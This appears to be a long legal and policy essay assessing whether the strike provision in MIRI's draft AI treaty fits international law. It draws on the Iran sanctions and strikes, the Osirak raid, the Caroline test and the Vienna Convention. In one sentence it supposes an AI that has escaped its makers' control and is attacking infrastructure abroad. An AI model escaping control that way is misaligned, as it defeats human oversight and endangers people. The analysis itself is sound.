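Iran has gone through the whole procedure twice. In September 2005 the IAEA board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear work, and in February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and ordered sanctions that December after Iran refused. By 2010 it had imposed three more rounds. American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks did even more economic damage.

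Under a 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers, Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. To get around the veto, the negotiators agreed that if a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Renewed sanctions were a much weaker punishment than the one Baruch had proposed, but powerful governments agreed to them.

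The United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the next year. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board again found Iran in noncompliance, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined, without waiting for the Security Council. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

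In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the complaint procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran. This revived six resolutions, which include a legal duty for Iran to suspend all enrichment, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025). Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions were validly restored. In September 2026 they vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members supported it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The sanctions are still in force for countries that recognize them.

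The IAEA board took another 15 months after the 2025 finding to formally refer Iran to the UN Security Council. It did so on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, voted against the referral. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, told Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, that the referral was "an exercise in futility".

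Inspectors have lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but when the IAEA board met in November 2026, they had not verified it for about a year and a half. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran has told the IAEA that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) also describes a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the 2025 strikes began and whose exact location the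 IAEA still does not know.

Bombing interrupted inspections in both Iraq and Iran, which is a serious concern for an AI treaty that depends on inspectors. The concern is smaller when the target is a country that never joined the treaty and never let inspectors in, but a strike there could still lead other countries to hide their chips.

### How often sanctions work

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined about 200 cases of sanctions from the twentieth century, most of them unrelated to nuclear weapons, and judged that roughly a third had at least partly succeeded. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 40 cases they had counted as successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He concluded that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

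In the late 1970s, American law made sanctions against nuclear proliferators a credible threat. Nicholas Miller found in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions had since been ineffective at stopping nuclear programs already under way, but that countries heavily dependent on the United States had become less likely to start one. He argues that sanctions seem less effective than they are because the governments most afraid of them avoid provoking them, while isolated governments go ahead and are sanctioned.

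Miller's result is fairly encouraging for an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead it together, and very few countries could afford to lose trade with both. North Korea survived sanctions partly because China kept trading with it. A joint threat of sanctions might therefore deter nearly every country from starting a large AI project. The threat would be much less useful against a government that already had the chips and was in a hurry.

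### Candor or a new power

Defenders of Article XII can credit threats of force with several arms-control successes. North Korea froze its reactor in 1994 while the United States was considering an attack. Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons in 2013 to avoid an American attack, and Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 as the United States prepared to invade. Libya abandoned its nuclear program in December 2003, months after Baghdad fell, although it had also been negotiating for years to escape sanctions. One commenter argued in 2026 that treaties are real only to the degree that someone credibly threatens to enforce them. On this view, Article XII only makes explicit a threat that violators already have reason to fear.

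Critics reply that these were exceptional cases outside the treaties, and that other governments often condemned the use of force. A commenter on the TIME essay pointed out that India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and developed nuclear weapons without military action against them. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but lifted most of them within a few years. A country that stayed out of the AI treaty and built a large cluster could expect much harsher treatment.

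Governments have sometimes used threats of force to control weapons, as the proposal's defenders say, so the proposal has some basis in international practice. But the defenders are wrong to call it ordinary treaty enforcement, because Article XII would do more than acknowledge that states sometimes use force. It would permit each member to attack and oblige the others not to retaliate.

MIRI has a reason for wanting more than the NPT provides. In a note to its Article I, *If Anyone Builds It* credits the NPT with keeping down the number of nuclear powers but observes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb anyway. The world survived these four new nuclear powers, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it would not survive one failure of the AI treaty. If the danger is real, this is a good argument for stricter enforcement, but such enforcement would depart from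 past practice.

### Whether powerful states obey

Some people who share Yudkowsky's fear of AI think that no treaty could work. A critic of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argued in 2026 that international law is largely a fiction when countries' interests diverge sharply. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders, but Russia later invaded. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years after it joined the treaty banning such weapons. North Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still built a bomb. The critic added that countries would have even more reason to cheat on an AI treaty, because their leaders might expect the first superintelligence to give them a decisive victory.

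Other readers replied that the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. North Korea badly wanted a bomb, but it took 21 years after joining the NPT to test one. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, so it is a poor guide to how well a treaty with inspectors would work. Leaders would also have far less reason to race for superintelligence if they came to believe it would kill them too.

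The NPT was only part of the reason for this. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also reduced the demand for nuclear weapons, and bombs are difficult and expensive to make. But the treaty gave governments a rule they could jointly support and inspectors who could expose a secret program. The critic's examples show only that treaties sometimes fail. A delay of 21 years would be a great success for supporters of an AI treaty if researchers used the time to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

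The critic is more convincing about the strongest countries. No one bombed Russia over Ukraine, because Russia has nuclear weapons, and no one could safely bomb the United States or China for breaking an AI treaty. One defender accepted this and pointed out that the NPT also has one rule for the nuclear powers and another for everyone else. The United States and China would have to rely on watching each other, and Article XII would mainly threaten weaker countries. The threat might still be useful, but those countries could reasonably call it unfair.

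### Article XII beside the older treaties

The table compares the main clauses of Article XII with their nearest equivalents in the NPT and the IAEA's statute, taken together, and in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also includes the draft AI treaty's rule on withdrawal.

| Clause | Draft AI treaty | NPT and IAEA statute | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for force | Claims a right of self-defense against superintelligence | None; the NPT's preamble recalls the ban on force | None; collective measures must conform with international law |
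| Trigger | "Credible evidence," which the acting state judges | The IAEA board finds noncompliance | A member ignores a request to correct a violation, or seriously damages the treaty's purpose |
| Who decides | Any one member | The board on referral, then the Security Council on sanctions or force | The conference of members, then the Security Council on force |
| Earlier steps | Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies | The board tells the country to correct the violation | The Executive Council sets a deadline for correcting it |
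| Strongest measure in the treaty system | Military attack | Loss of technical help and membership privileges | Loss of treaty rights, and collective measures without force |
| Countries outside the treaty | May face attack | Have no duties, but members may sell them nuclear material only under safeguards | Have no duties, but members may not trade certain chemicals with them |
| Protection for an attacker | Other members promise not to retaliate | None | None |
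| Review of an attack | By the Executive Council, afterward | None, since the treaty authorizes no attack | None, since the treaty authorizes no attack |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice; the risk of attack continues | Three months' notice | Ninety days' notice |

The draft treaty differs most clearly from older treaties in the role it gives the Security Council. Under the older treaties, only the Council can authorize force against a violator, while Article XII of the draft lists an appeal to the Council among the milder steps a state might try before attacking. One reason for the change is speed. Sanctions came 15 months after the finding of noncompliance in Iran's first case, and more than three and a half years after North Korea's withdrawal. A large cluster of AI chips could exceed the draft treaty's training limit within days.

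A faster procedure can still require countries to decide together. In *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, Koplow (2016), a law professor at Georgetown, considered how to enforce a treaty abolishing all nuclear weapons. He doubted that the nuclear powers would disarm if a single veto could protect a violator, so he proposed a new body whose members could authorize force by a large majority, with no veto. The UN Charter poses two legal obstacles. It overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and lawyers generally regard its ban on force as a rule that no treaty can set aside. Koplow calls it "a close case" but concludes that such a body would be lawful, because the countries that joined would have agreed in advance to its power to use force against them. If one state or a self-appointed group attacked a violator without the body's authorization, he would regard that as "vigilante action" in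 breach of international law.

MIRI could adopt much of this design by requiring a vote before any Protective Action and adding enough members to the Executive Council that neither the United States nor China could block the action. The Executive Council could vote within hours if its members had agreed on the standard of evidence beforehand. Koplow's argument would then support a strike on a member that cheated, but not on a country that had never joined. Striking a non-member would still require the Security Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defense.

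## The law on striking before an attack

MIRI's draft treaty justifies its strikes as self-defense, which is hard to claim against a country that hasn't attacked anyone.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. An airstrike on a data center abroad falls under this ban even if the attacker wants no territory and leaves the government in power. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, reasoned in 1996 that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be. This is awkward for MIRI, because its case for Article XII depends on telling every government in advance what would bring an attack.

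Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs," and lets other states help if the victim asks. The defender must report to the Security Council immediately, and its force must be necessary and proportionate. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) adds that the state using force bears the burden of justifying it.

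The Security Council can act much earlier. Article 39 requires only a "threat to the peace," which need not be military or even deliberate. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though it did not authorize force. It could also call the development of superintelligence a threat to the peace and authorize a strike on any country building it, whether or not that country had joined the AI treaty.

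A veto could block this, and a large group of countries can't simply take over the Council's role. Article 53 forbids even regional organizations to take enforcement action without the Council's permission. Some lawyers think the General Assembly could approve force when a veto blocks the Council, under a 1950 procedure called Uniting for Peace. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a critique of the war on Iran, considers that argument plausible. If they are right, the treaty's members could get around a veto, but they would first have to persuade most of the world's countries.

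### The Caroline test

In 1837 Canadian rebels were using an American steamboat, the Caroline, to carry supplies across the Niagara River. British forces crossed into New York at night, set the boat on fire and sent it drifting toward the falls. At least one American died. When Britain claimed self-defense, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that it had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

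Lawyers still use this standard, the Caroline test, to decide when a country may strike first. Pre-emptive force can satisfy it, because the attack being stopped is about to happen, as when enemy bombers are on the runway with their engines running. Preventive force is used against a more distant danger, as when a government bombs a rival's shipyard because the rival's navy might be stronger in ten years. Politicians often call preventive attacks pre-emptive, which sounds more urgent and is easier to defend.

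Marko Milanovic, a law professor at the University of Reading, describes three positions, according to Middle East Eye. The strict reading of Article 51 allows self-defense only after an attack. A more permissive view also allows it when an attack is imminent. The broadest view allows preventive force, which Milanovic considers unlawful under the Charter.

Most of the serious disagreement is between the first two positions. *Striking Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), an open letter on Völkerrechtsblog with 15 signatories, defends the strict reading. It calls the Caroline test obsolete and quotes an early commentary that the Charter "does not admit self-defence against a threat." D'Alessandra replies that anticipatory self-defense is controversial but remains part of customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as binding. The permissive view is more sensible,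 since a country shouldn't have to wait for the first bomb to land, though it still requires an imminent attack.

### "Pre-emptive" in the draft treaty

The version of Article XII on the If Anyone Builds It website claims that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI." By the usual definitions, this is mostly preventive rather than pre-emptive force, because it aims to stop a dangerous technology from being created even if nobody is about to attack.

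The draft allows a party to act when a state or company "imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at superintelligence. The Caroline test requires the attack to be imminent, but under the draft, imminent work is enough. If a country planned to start a training run next week, and that run was one of dozens on the way to a superintelligence five years later, it would meet the draft's condition for a strike. It would fail the Caroline test because the superintelligence would still be five years away.

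MIRI could answer that nobody knows how far any training run is from disaster, so waiting for certainty means waiting too long. That may be a good reason to change the law on self-defense, but in making this argument MIRI would concede that the strike goes beyond current law.

### Whether building an AI is an armed attack

The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. It ruled that giving rebels weapons or other support does not qualify. Running computers within a country's own borders is much further from an armed attack than arming another country's rebels.

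Lack of hostile intent is another obstacle. Sharon (2026) explains in *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar* that lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defense usually require the enemy to have both the capability and the intent to attack. A company that builds a superintelligence to cure diseases and get rich doesn't intend to attack anyone, and if the AI killed everyone, that would be an accident. The International Court also gave some weight to intent in 2003, when it rejected an American claim of self-defense partly because the evidence did not show that Iran had aimed a missile and some mines specifically at American ships.

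International law normally deals with accidental harm by making the responsible country pay. When fumes from a smelter in British Columbia damaged farms in Washington State, arbitrators ordered Canada to pay compensation and required the smelter to limit its emissions. Compensation wouldn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it. This is a gap in the law on accidents, but it doesn't make an accident count as an attack.

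A legal defense called the plea of necessity seems to fit better. It excuses a state for breaking an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, even if nobody intended the danger. In 1967 British aircraft bombed the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that had run aground off Cornwall outside British waters, to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the tanker was an abandoned wreck at sea, and D'Alessandra notes that the plea does not cover military intervention in another country.

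The answer would be different if a government announced that it was building a superintelligence to disarm and conquer its enemies, because its intent would be hostile and its project would resemble a nuclear weapons program. The case for self-defense would be stronger still if an AI under a government's control were already shutting down hospitals and power grids abroad, since many governments accept that a cyberattack can be an armed attack if it does as much damage as bombs. If the AI had escaped its makers' control, other states might claim a right to strike because the host country could not stop it, an argument the United States has used to justify strikes on terrorist groups. But Yudkowsky expects that humanity would already have lost by then, so the legal case for a strike would be strongest when he thinks a strike would be useless.

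### Imminence as the last chance to act

Some governments have tried to solve this problem by calling an attack imminent when they have one last chance to stop it. D'Alessandra calls this the contextual meaning of imminence and distinguishes it from the temporal meaning, that the attack is on its way. Suppose a terrorist with a stolen bomb is about to board a ship and disappear for months. A strike today might be the only way to stop an attack next year, so a government that uses the contextual meaning could call that attack imminent.

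Israel, Britain and Australia have advanced this interpretation, but most states have not adopted it, according to Just Security. The American government similarly argues that self-defense cannot require a state to wait until an openly hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because by then "the last effective opportunity" to protect civilians may have passed. This argument appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026).

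MIRI's argument is the same, with a superintelligence in place of the missile, and it is probably the best legal defense of Article XII. But the contextual test relaxes only the timing requirement. The other side must still have the intent and capability to attack, and the American argument is about a government that has openly threatened others. It gives much less support to a strike on an ambitious technology company in a friendly country.

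Nobody knows how to identify the last chance to strike, which would come shortly before the AI could copy itself elsewhere. It is almost certainly later than the construction of a cluster, which was Yudkowsky's trigger in 2023, or a training run just above the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. A half-built data center will usually still be there next month, so governments would have time for inspections, sanctions or sabotage. If uncertainty about the last chance were enough to justify striking early, the imminence requirement would no longer restrict anyone.

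The test would be more useful if governments agreed beforehand on what counts as evidence that time has run out. For example, they could agree to count a country that has refused inspectors and is days from completing a training run far larger than any before it.

### Why a treaty cannot settle this alone

Under MIRI's draft treaty, member countries declare that Protective Actions are self-defense, but that declaration can't bind a country outside the agreement. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* provides that a treaty creates no obligations for a third state "without its consent," and Article 35 requires the state to accept them expressly and in writing. The draft's ban on unsupervised chips therefore doesn't apply to a country that rejected the treaty. Other governments might still accuse that country of breaching an older duty not to let activities on its territory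 harm its neighbors.

A treaty rule can become customary law if enough countries follow it because they believe it is law. The compute limits might eventually bind countries that never signed the treaty in this way, though a country that objected from the start could usually claim an exemption. But a universal ban on superintelligence would not by itself create a right to bomb violators. The ban on torture, for example, binds every country but does not allow airstrikes against governments that torture prisoners.

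The UN Charter also limits what the AI treaty's members can promise one another. Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under any other treaty. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against a state that had bombed a data center, the members would have to impose them, despite their promise in Article XII of the AI treaty not to punish a Protective Action. Xu (2025) likewise argues in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* that America's alliance commitments to Israel could not make an unlawful attack on Iran lawful.

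The most serious risk comes from Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, which voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states can't set aside even by agreement. Lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as such a rule. Article 44 doesn't allow states to save the rest of such a treaty by removing the offending clause. If Article XII were found to authorize aggression, the chip limits and inspections could be void too.

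Judges would probably try to avoid that result. Article XII of the draft treaty appeals to the right of self-defense, so they could read it as allowing only strikes that the UN Charter already permits. MIRI could make this reading much safer by copying the phrase "in conformity with international law" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty would then survive, but Article XII would add nothing to a state's existing right to attack a non-member.

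Threats could also undermine the treaty itself, because Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* voids any treaty obtained by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. A small country that joined the AI treaty to stop its neighbors from bombing a data center could later argue that its signature was invalid. The open letter from Völkerrechtsblog makes a related complaint about President Trump, who gave Iran 60 days to make a nuclear deal and, after Israel attacked, told Iran it should have listened.

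### Consent in advance

The law is more favorable to strikes on the treaty's own members. A government may invite foreign forces onto its territory, as Iraq did in 2014 when it asked the United States for help against the Islamic State. The American bombing did not breach Iraq's rights, because the Iraqi government had consented to it. It is less clear whether a government can give such consent years beforehand, for an attack it may no longer want when the time comes.

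The African Union's founding treaty is the nearest precedent. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state, by decision of its assembly, in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. According to Just Security, working through a regional organization in this way has sizable support among states, but they have not developed it in practice.

Cyprus is a less encouraging example. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order if joint action proved impossible. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and it occupied more than a third of the island. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force. The case shows the danger of giving standing permission to one state with interests of its own, and Article XII gives such permission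 to every member.

Suppose a state that has joined the treaty elects a new president, who expels the inspectors and warns other countries to keep their aircraft away. Lawyers who think a state must consent at the time of a strike would call an attack illegal. Koplow, who proposed a body to enforce nuclear disarmament, assumes that a state can bind itself in advance. His view is reasonable while the state remains a member, because otherwise a violator could escape enforcement just by objecting to it. It is much less convincing once the state has properly withdrawn, because leaving should end the other members' right to punish it. The draft would leave former members exposed to attack indefinitely.

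### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel's attack on Iran on June 13, 2025, was a test of the last-chance argument. Israel struck nuclear facilities, military bases, senior officials and a state television station, and killed nuclear scientists. *Airstrikes on Iran* (Mekay, 2025) gives an early count of at least 224 dead in Iran, mostly civilians, and 24 in Israel. Iran's government later put the country's death toll at more than 1,000. On June 22, the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

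Israel argued that Iran was in the final stages of assembling a nuclear weapon and that this was the last window of opportunity to stop it. The United States told the Security Council that it was helping Israel defend itself. Israel kept most of its intelligence secret. Four days after the first strikes, the head of the IAEA said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

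Most international lawyers who commented thought the attacks were illegal. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame told Mekay that pre-emptive strikes break international law unless the Security Council authorizes them. Xu accepts that an imminent attack might justify self-defense, but found no sign that Iran was preparing one. Xu also argues that Iranian leaders' threats to destroy Israel do not count as an armed attack.

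Other lawyers disagreed. Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, thought the Israeli operation might qualify as lawful anticipatory self-defense. An article published by a University of Pennsylvania center, and cited in the legal magazine JUSTICE, called the attack "fully justified" in its title. The Israeli scholars Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen defended the attack on different grounds, as they recall in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026). They thought it failed the test of imminence but was part of a war that Iran had already joined through armed groups such as Hamas. Xu answers that a major new offensive after months of relative quiet needs its own justification.

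The 120 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement condemned Israel's attack as "wanton" and "unprovoked." French President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that the American strikes had no legal framework but saw "a legitimacy" in destroying Iran's nuclear facilities.

This is a discouraging precedent for Article XII. Iran had threatened Israel for decades, fired missiles at it in 2024 and enriched uranium close to weapons grade, yet most lawyers still did not think an attack was imminent. A foreign AI company would probably have no record of hostility. A superintelligence might do far more harm than a nuclear bomb, but under the law the severity of an attack matters only if an attack is coming.

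### The war that began in February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and an Israeli strike killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States said it aimed to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy and to keep the country from ever getting nuclear weapons. By late March the war had killed nearly 2,000 people across the region, according to D'Alessandra. The dead included about 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' school that American forces apparently hit because of outdated intelligence.

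American officials gave several justifications for attacking Iran. Trump spoke at various times of protecting Iranian protesters, replacing the government and ending the nuclear threat. Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that Israel was going to attack anyway, so the United States had to strike before Iran retaliated against American forces. He later retracted this. The lawyer Eliav Lieblich pointed out that a country can't claim self-defense against retaliation for an attack it takes part in.

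The American government eventually argued that it was already in an armed conflict with Iran. On this view, the ceasefire of June 2025 was only a pause, so the February attack didn't need to meet the test of imminence. The government added that the attack would have been necessary and proportionate even if it had been a new use of force (Jewish Virtual Library reproduces the argument). Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argues in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the American letter to the UN failed to identify a legal basis. Even if the ongoing-conflict argument were right, it would not help justify strikes to enforce the AI treaty, because most countries that might build a superintelligence are not at war with the treaty's members.

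Lawyers were more united than in 2025. Shany and Cohen report a broad consensus that the operation went beyond lawful self-defense, and they too thought Israel's case had weakened since the ceasefires. Schmitt and two colleagues had concluded before the attack that the justification he considered possible in 2025 no longer existed. Milanovic called the strikes "manifestly illegal," according to Common Dreams. In a letter reproduced in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*, more than 100 experts found no evidence of an imminent Iranian threat. David Wolfson, the British Conservatives' shadow attorney general, was one of the few prominent lawyers to reject such conclusions.

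The war also exposed a weakness in the last-chance test. In June 2025 Israel had justified its attack as the last opportunity to stop Iran. Less than nine months later, Sharon reports, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu defended a new attack by arguing that Israel would not get another chance to act. He may have been right that Iran was moving its programs underground. But a test that the same government can claim to meet twice in nine months does little to restrain it, and a government worried about AI could make the same claim whenever another country ordered more chips.

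### How governments reacted in 2026

Many governments judged the operation less harshly than the lawyers did. Shany and Cohen note that Canada and Australia supported it within hours, and that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies." Belgium's foreign minister admitted that the operation did not comply with international law but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy denied that it was legal, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

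On March 11 the Security Council passed Resolution 2817 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It demanded that Iran stop attacking its Arab neighbors, most of which had taken no part in the war, and did not mention the American and Israeli attack. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) attributes this omission to the American veto and denies that the omission shows the attack was lawful. This is the better interpretation, since no resolution against the United States could have passed.

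Allies that sympathized with the aim still took legal precautions. Britain's attorney general decided that the country could not take part in the initial strikes, and several governments refused to let American forces attack from their bases. D'Alessandra explains that states have a duty not to assist aggression. If members of the AI treaty bombed a data center without a good legal basis, other governments might likewise refuse to let the attacking aircraft refuel or cross their airspace. A promise by the treaty's members to cooperate would not override the Charter.

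### Unlawful is different from extremist

Many mainstream politicians supported these attacks. In June 2025 most Israelis backed the strikes on Iran, and so did the opposition leader, Yair Lapid. Americans were more divided over the 2026 war, but both houses of Congress narrowly rejected resolutions to curb it. If recommending an illegal attack were enough to make someone an extremist, a large share of elected politicians in both countries would be extremists, as would several allied leaders.

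A critic can accept that conclusion, as Cassam's remarks on the Iraq war suggest he would. But the critic cannot then consistently call Yudkowsky an extremist for proposing an unlawful strike on a data center while treating these politicians' support for an unlawful war as an ordinary political opinion. This comparison does not justify the strike, because a popular war can still be aggression.

### Illegal but morally justified

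Some people accept that an attack is illegal but still think it is right. The phrase "illegal but legitimate" became known after NATO bombed Yugoslavia without Security Council permission in 1999 to stop atrocities in Kosovo. Shany told Sharon that "law doesn't always reflect morality" and that there was a moral case for stopping governments that sponsor terrorism and oppress their people. Wolfson went further, writing that international law would become immoral if it forced democracies to stand by during mass murder. The law professor Julian Ku, in *After Iran, international law no longer fits reality*, complains that international lawyers defend rules that miss real moral differences between wars.

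Just Security rejects this defense of the attack on Iran. It argues that the United States and Israel did not act like countries trying to improve the law, because they sought no international approval and offered no rule they would also let their enemies use. This is a fair test, and the AI treaty does better on it because its members would publish their rule in advance, try to persuade other countries to join, and accept the same limits on their own chips.

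Shany and Cohen also discuss a right of self-preservation, under which the law could not stop a state from protecting itself against a threat to its existence. This would suit Article XII better than ordinary self-defense, because it requires no armed attack. But lawyers dispute that any such right has returned, for example in Just Security's *Self-Preservation and the Erosion of International Law*. The right would also be dangerously broad. If a 10 percent chance of human extinction counts as such a threat, China could already claim a right to bomb American data centers without any treaty, and the United States could claim the same right against China.

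Breaking the law could still be right in some cases. Inspectors from several rival countries might agree that a data center was days from producing a superintelligence its makers could not control, the owners might refuse to stop, and a permanent member of the Security Council might veto any action. With a danger that clear, it would be absurd to let everyone die to comply with the Charter. Article XII of the draft, however, would let one state attack on evidence that nobody else had examined, over a training run that might be harmless. Defending that strike as illegal but moral means trusting a single government's judgment in exactly the situation where there are good reasons, reflected in the law, not to.

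## The 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel acted on its own judgment and without international authorization, and international inspectors had found nothing wrong at the site. Yudkowsky has cited the raid as a precedent for bombing a data center, while some of his critics cite it as an example of unlawful force. Researchers have since learned much about what Iraq did next, so the case is also evidence on whether such strikes work.

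### A reactor under inspection

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which forms when uranium sits in a running reactor. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to sell it Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor that would make plutonium much less efficiently, as political scientist Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*.

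Israel had reasons to be suspicious. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly described the purchase as "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon." Iraq had plenty of oil and little need for nuclear power. France offered a new fuel that was unsuitable for bombs, but Iraq insisted on fuel enriched to 93 percent, which is suitable, and France shipped about 12 kilograms of it in 1980.

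But Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear work. IAEA inspectors expected to visit the working reactor every two to four weeks, and French technicians were there every day. The inspectors had last visited in January 1981 and were due back in June. They had found no sign that Iraq was diverting nuclear material to weapons.

### Israel's decision to attack

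Israel tried other methods first. Reiter writes that its agents damaged the reactor's cores in an explosion at a French factory in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers working for the Iraqi program. In July 1980 Prime Minister Menachem Begin asked the United States to stop shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. The American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, warned Washington that Israel might soon act alone. But according to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, the incoming Reagan administration lost or ignored his warnings and was surprised by the attack.

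Begin's government explained the timing in its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981). The government had learned that the reactor would start up in July or September. Bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people, so Israel would have had to stand by while Iraq made bombs.

The start-up date was therefore a deadline for bombing the reactor safely, while an Iraqi nuclear attack was much further off. The legal scholar Tom Ruys (2018) notes in *Israel's Airstrike Against Iraq's Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* that Israel acknowledged Iraq could not have a nuclear weapon before 1985. Experts disagreed about how dangerous the fallout would have been. Begin had another deadline, a general election on June 30. The opposition Labor Party accused him of timing the raid to win votes, according to JTA's *Israel Raid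 Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*.

### The raid and Begin's defense of it

Eight F-16 and six F-15 jets crossed Jordan and Saudi Arabia at low altitude. The bombing took less than two minutes and destroyed the reactor, which had cost $275 million.

Israel chose a Sunday because it expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts to have the day off. In a statement two days later, it claimed that none of them had been hurt, but the bombs had killed a French technician. Ruys puts the death toll at four, while Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts eleven deaths, the technician and ten Iraqi soldiers.

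Begin told reporters that without the raid "another Holocaust would have happened in the history of the Jewish people." He called the raid a "morally supreme act of national self-defense," according to TIME's *Attack*. He promised to destroy the reactor again if Iraq rebuilt it, and never to let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Israelis later named this policy the Begin Doctrine.

Some of Begin's evidence was poor. His government claimed Saddam had openly said the reactor was meant for use against Israel, but Ruys reports that the government had taken the quotation out of context. France and the IAEA denied that Iraq could easily use the reactor for weapons. Begin may still have been sincere. A leader who remembers the Holocaust may see a distant danger as mortal, which is a good reason to have someone else check the evidence before an attack.

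### Condemnation without punishment

In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted on June 19, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and called on Israel not to repeat it. The Council considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" and urged Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It also called the raid "a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards regime," because Israel had bombed a site that inspectors were checking.

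The United States voted for the resolution, and no government defended the raid in the UN debates. Britain accepted that a country might strike first against an imminent attack but did not believe Israel had faced one. In a letter from 10 Downing Street (1981), Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher rejected the argument that Israel and Iraq had been at war since 1948, because Iraq had not fought Israel for some years. Sweden warned that Israel's idea of self-defense could cover "all conceivable future dangers, subjectively defined."

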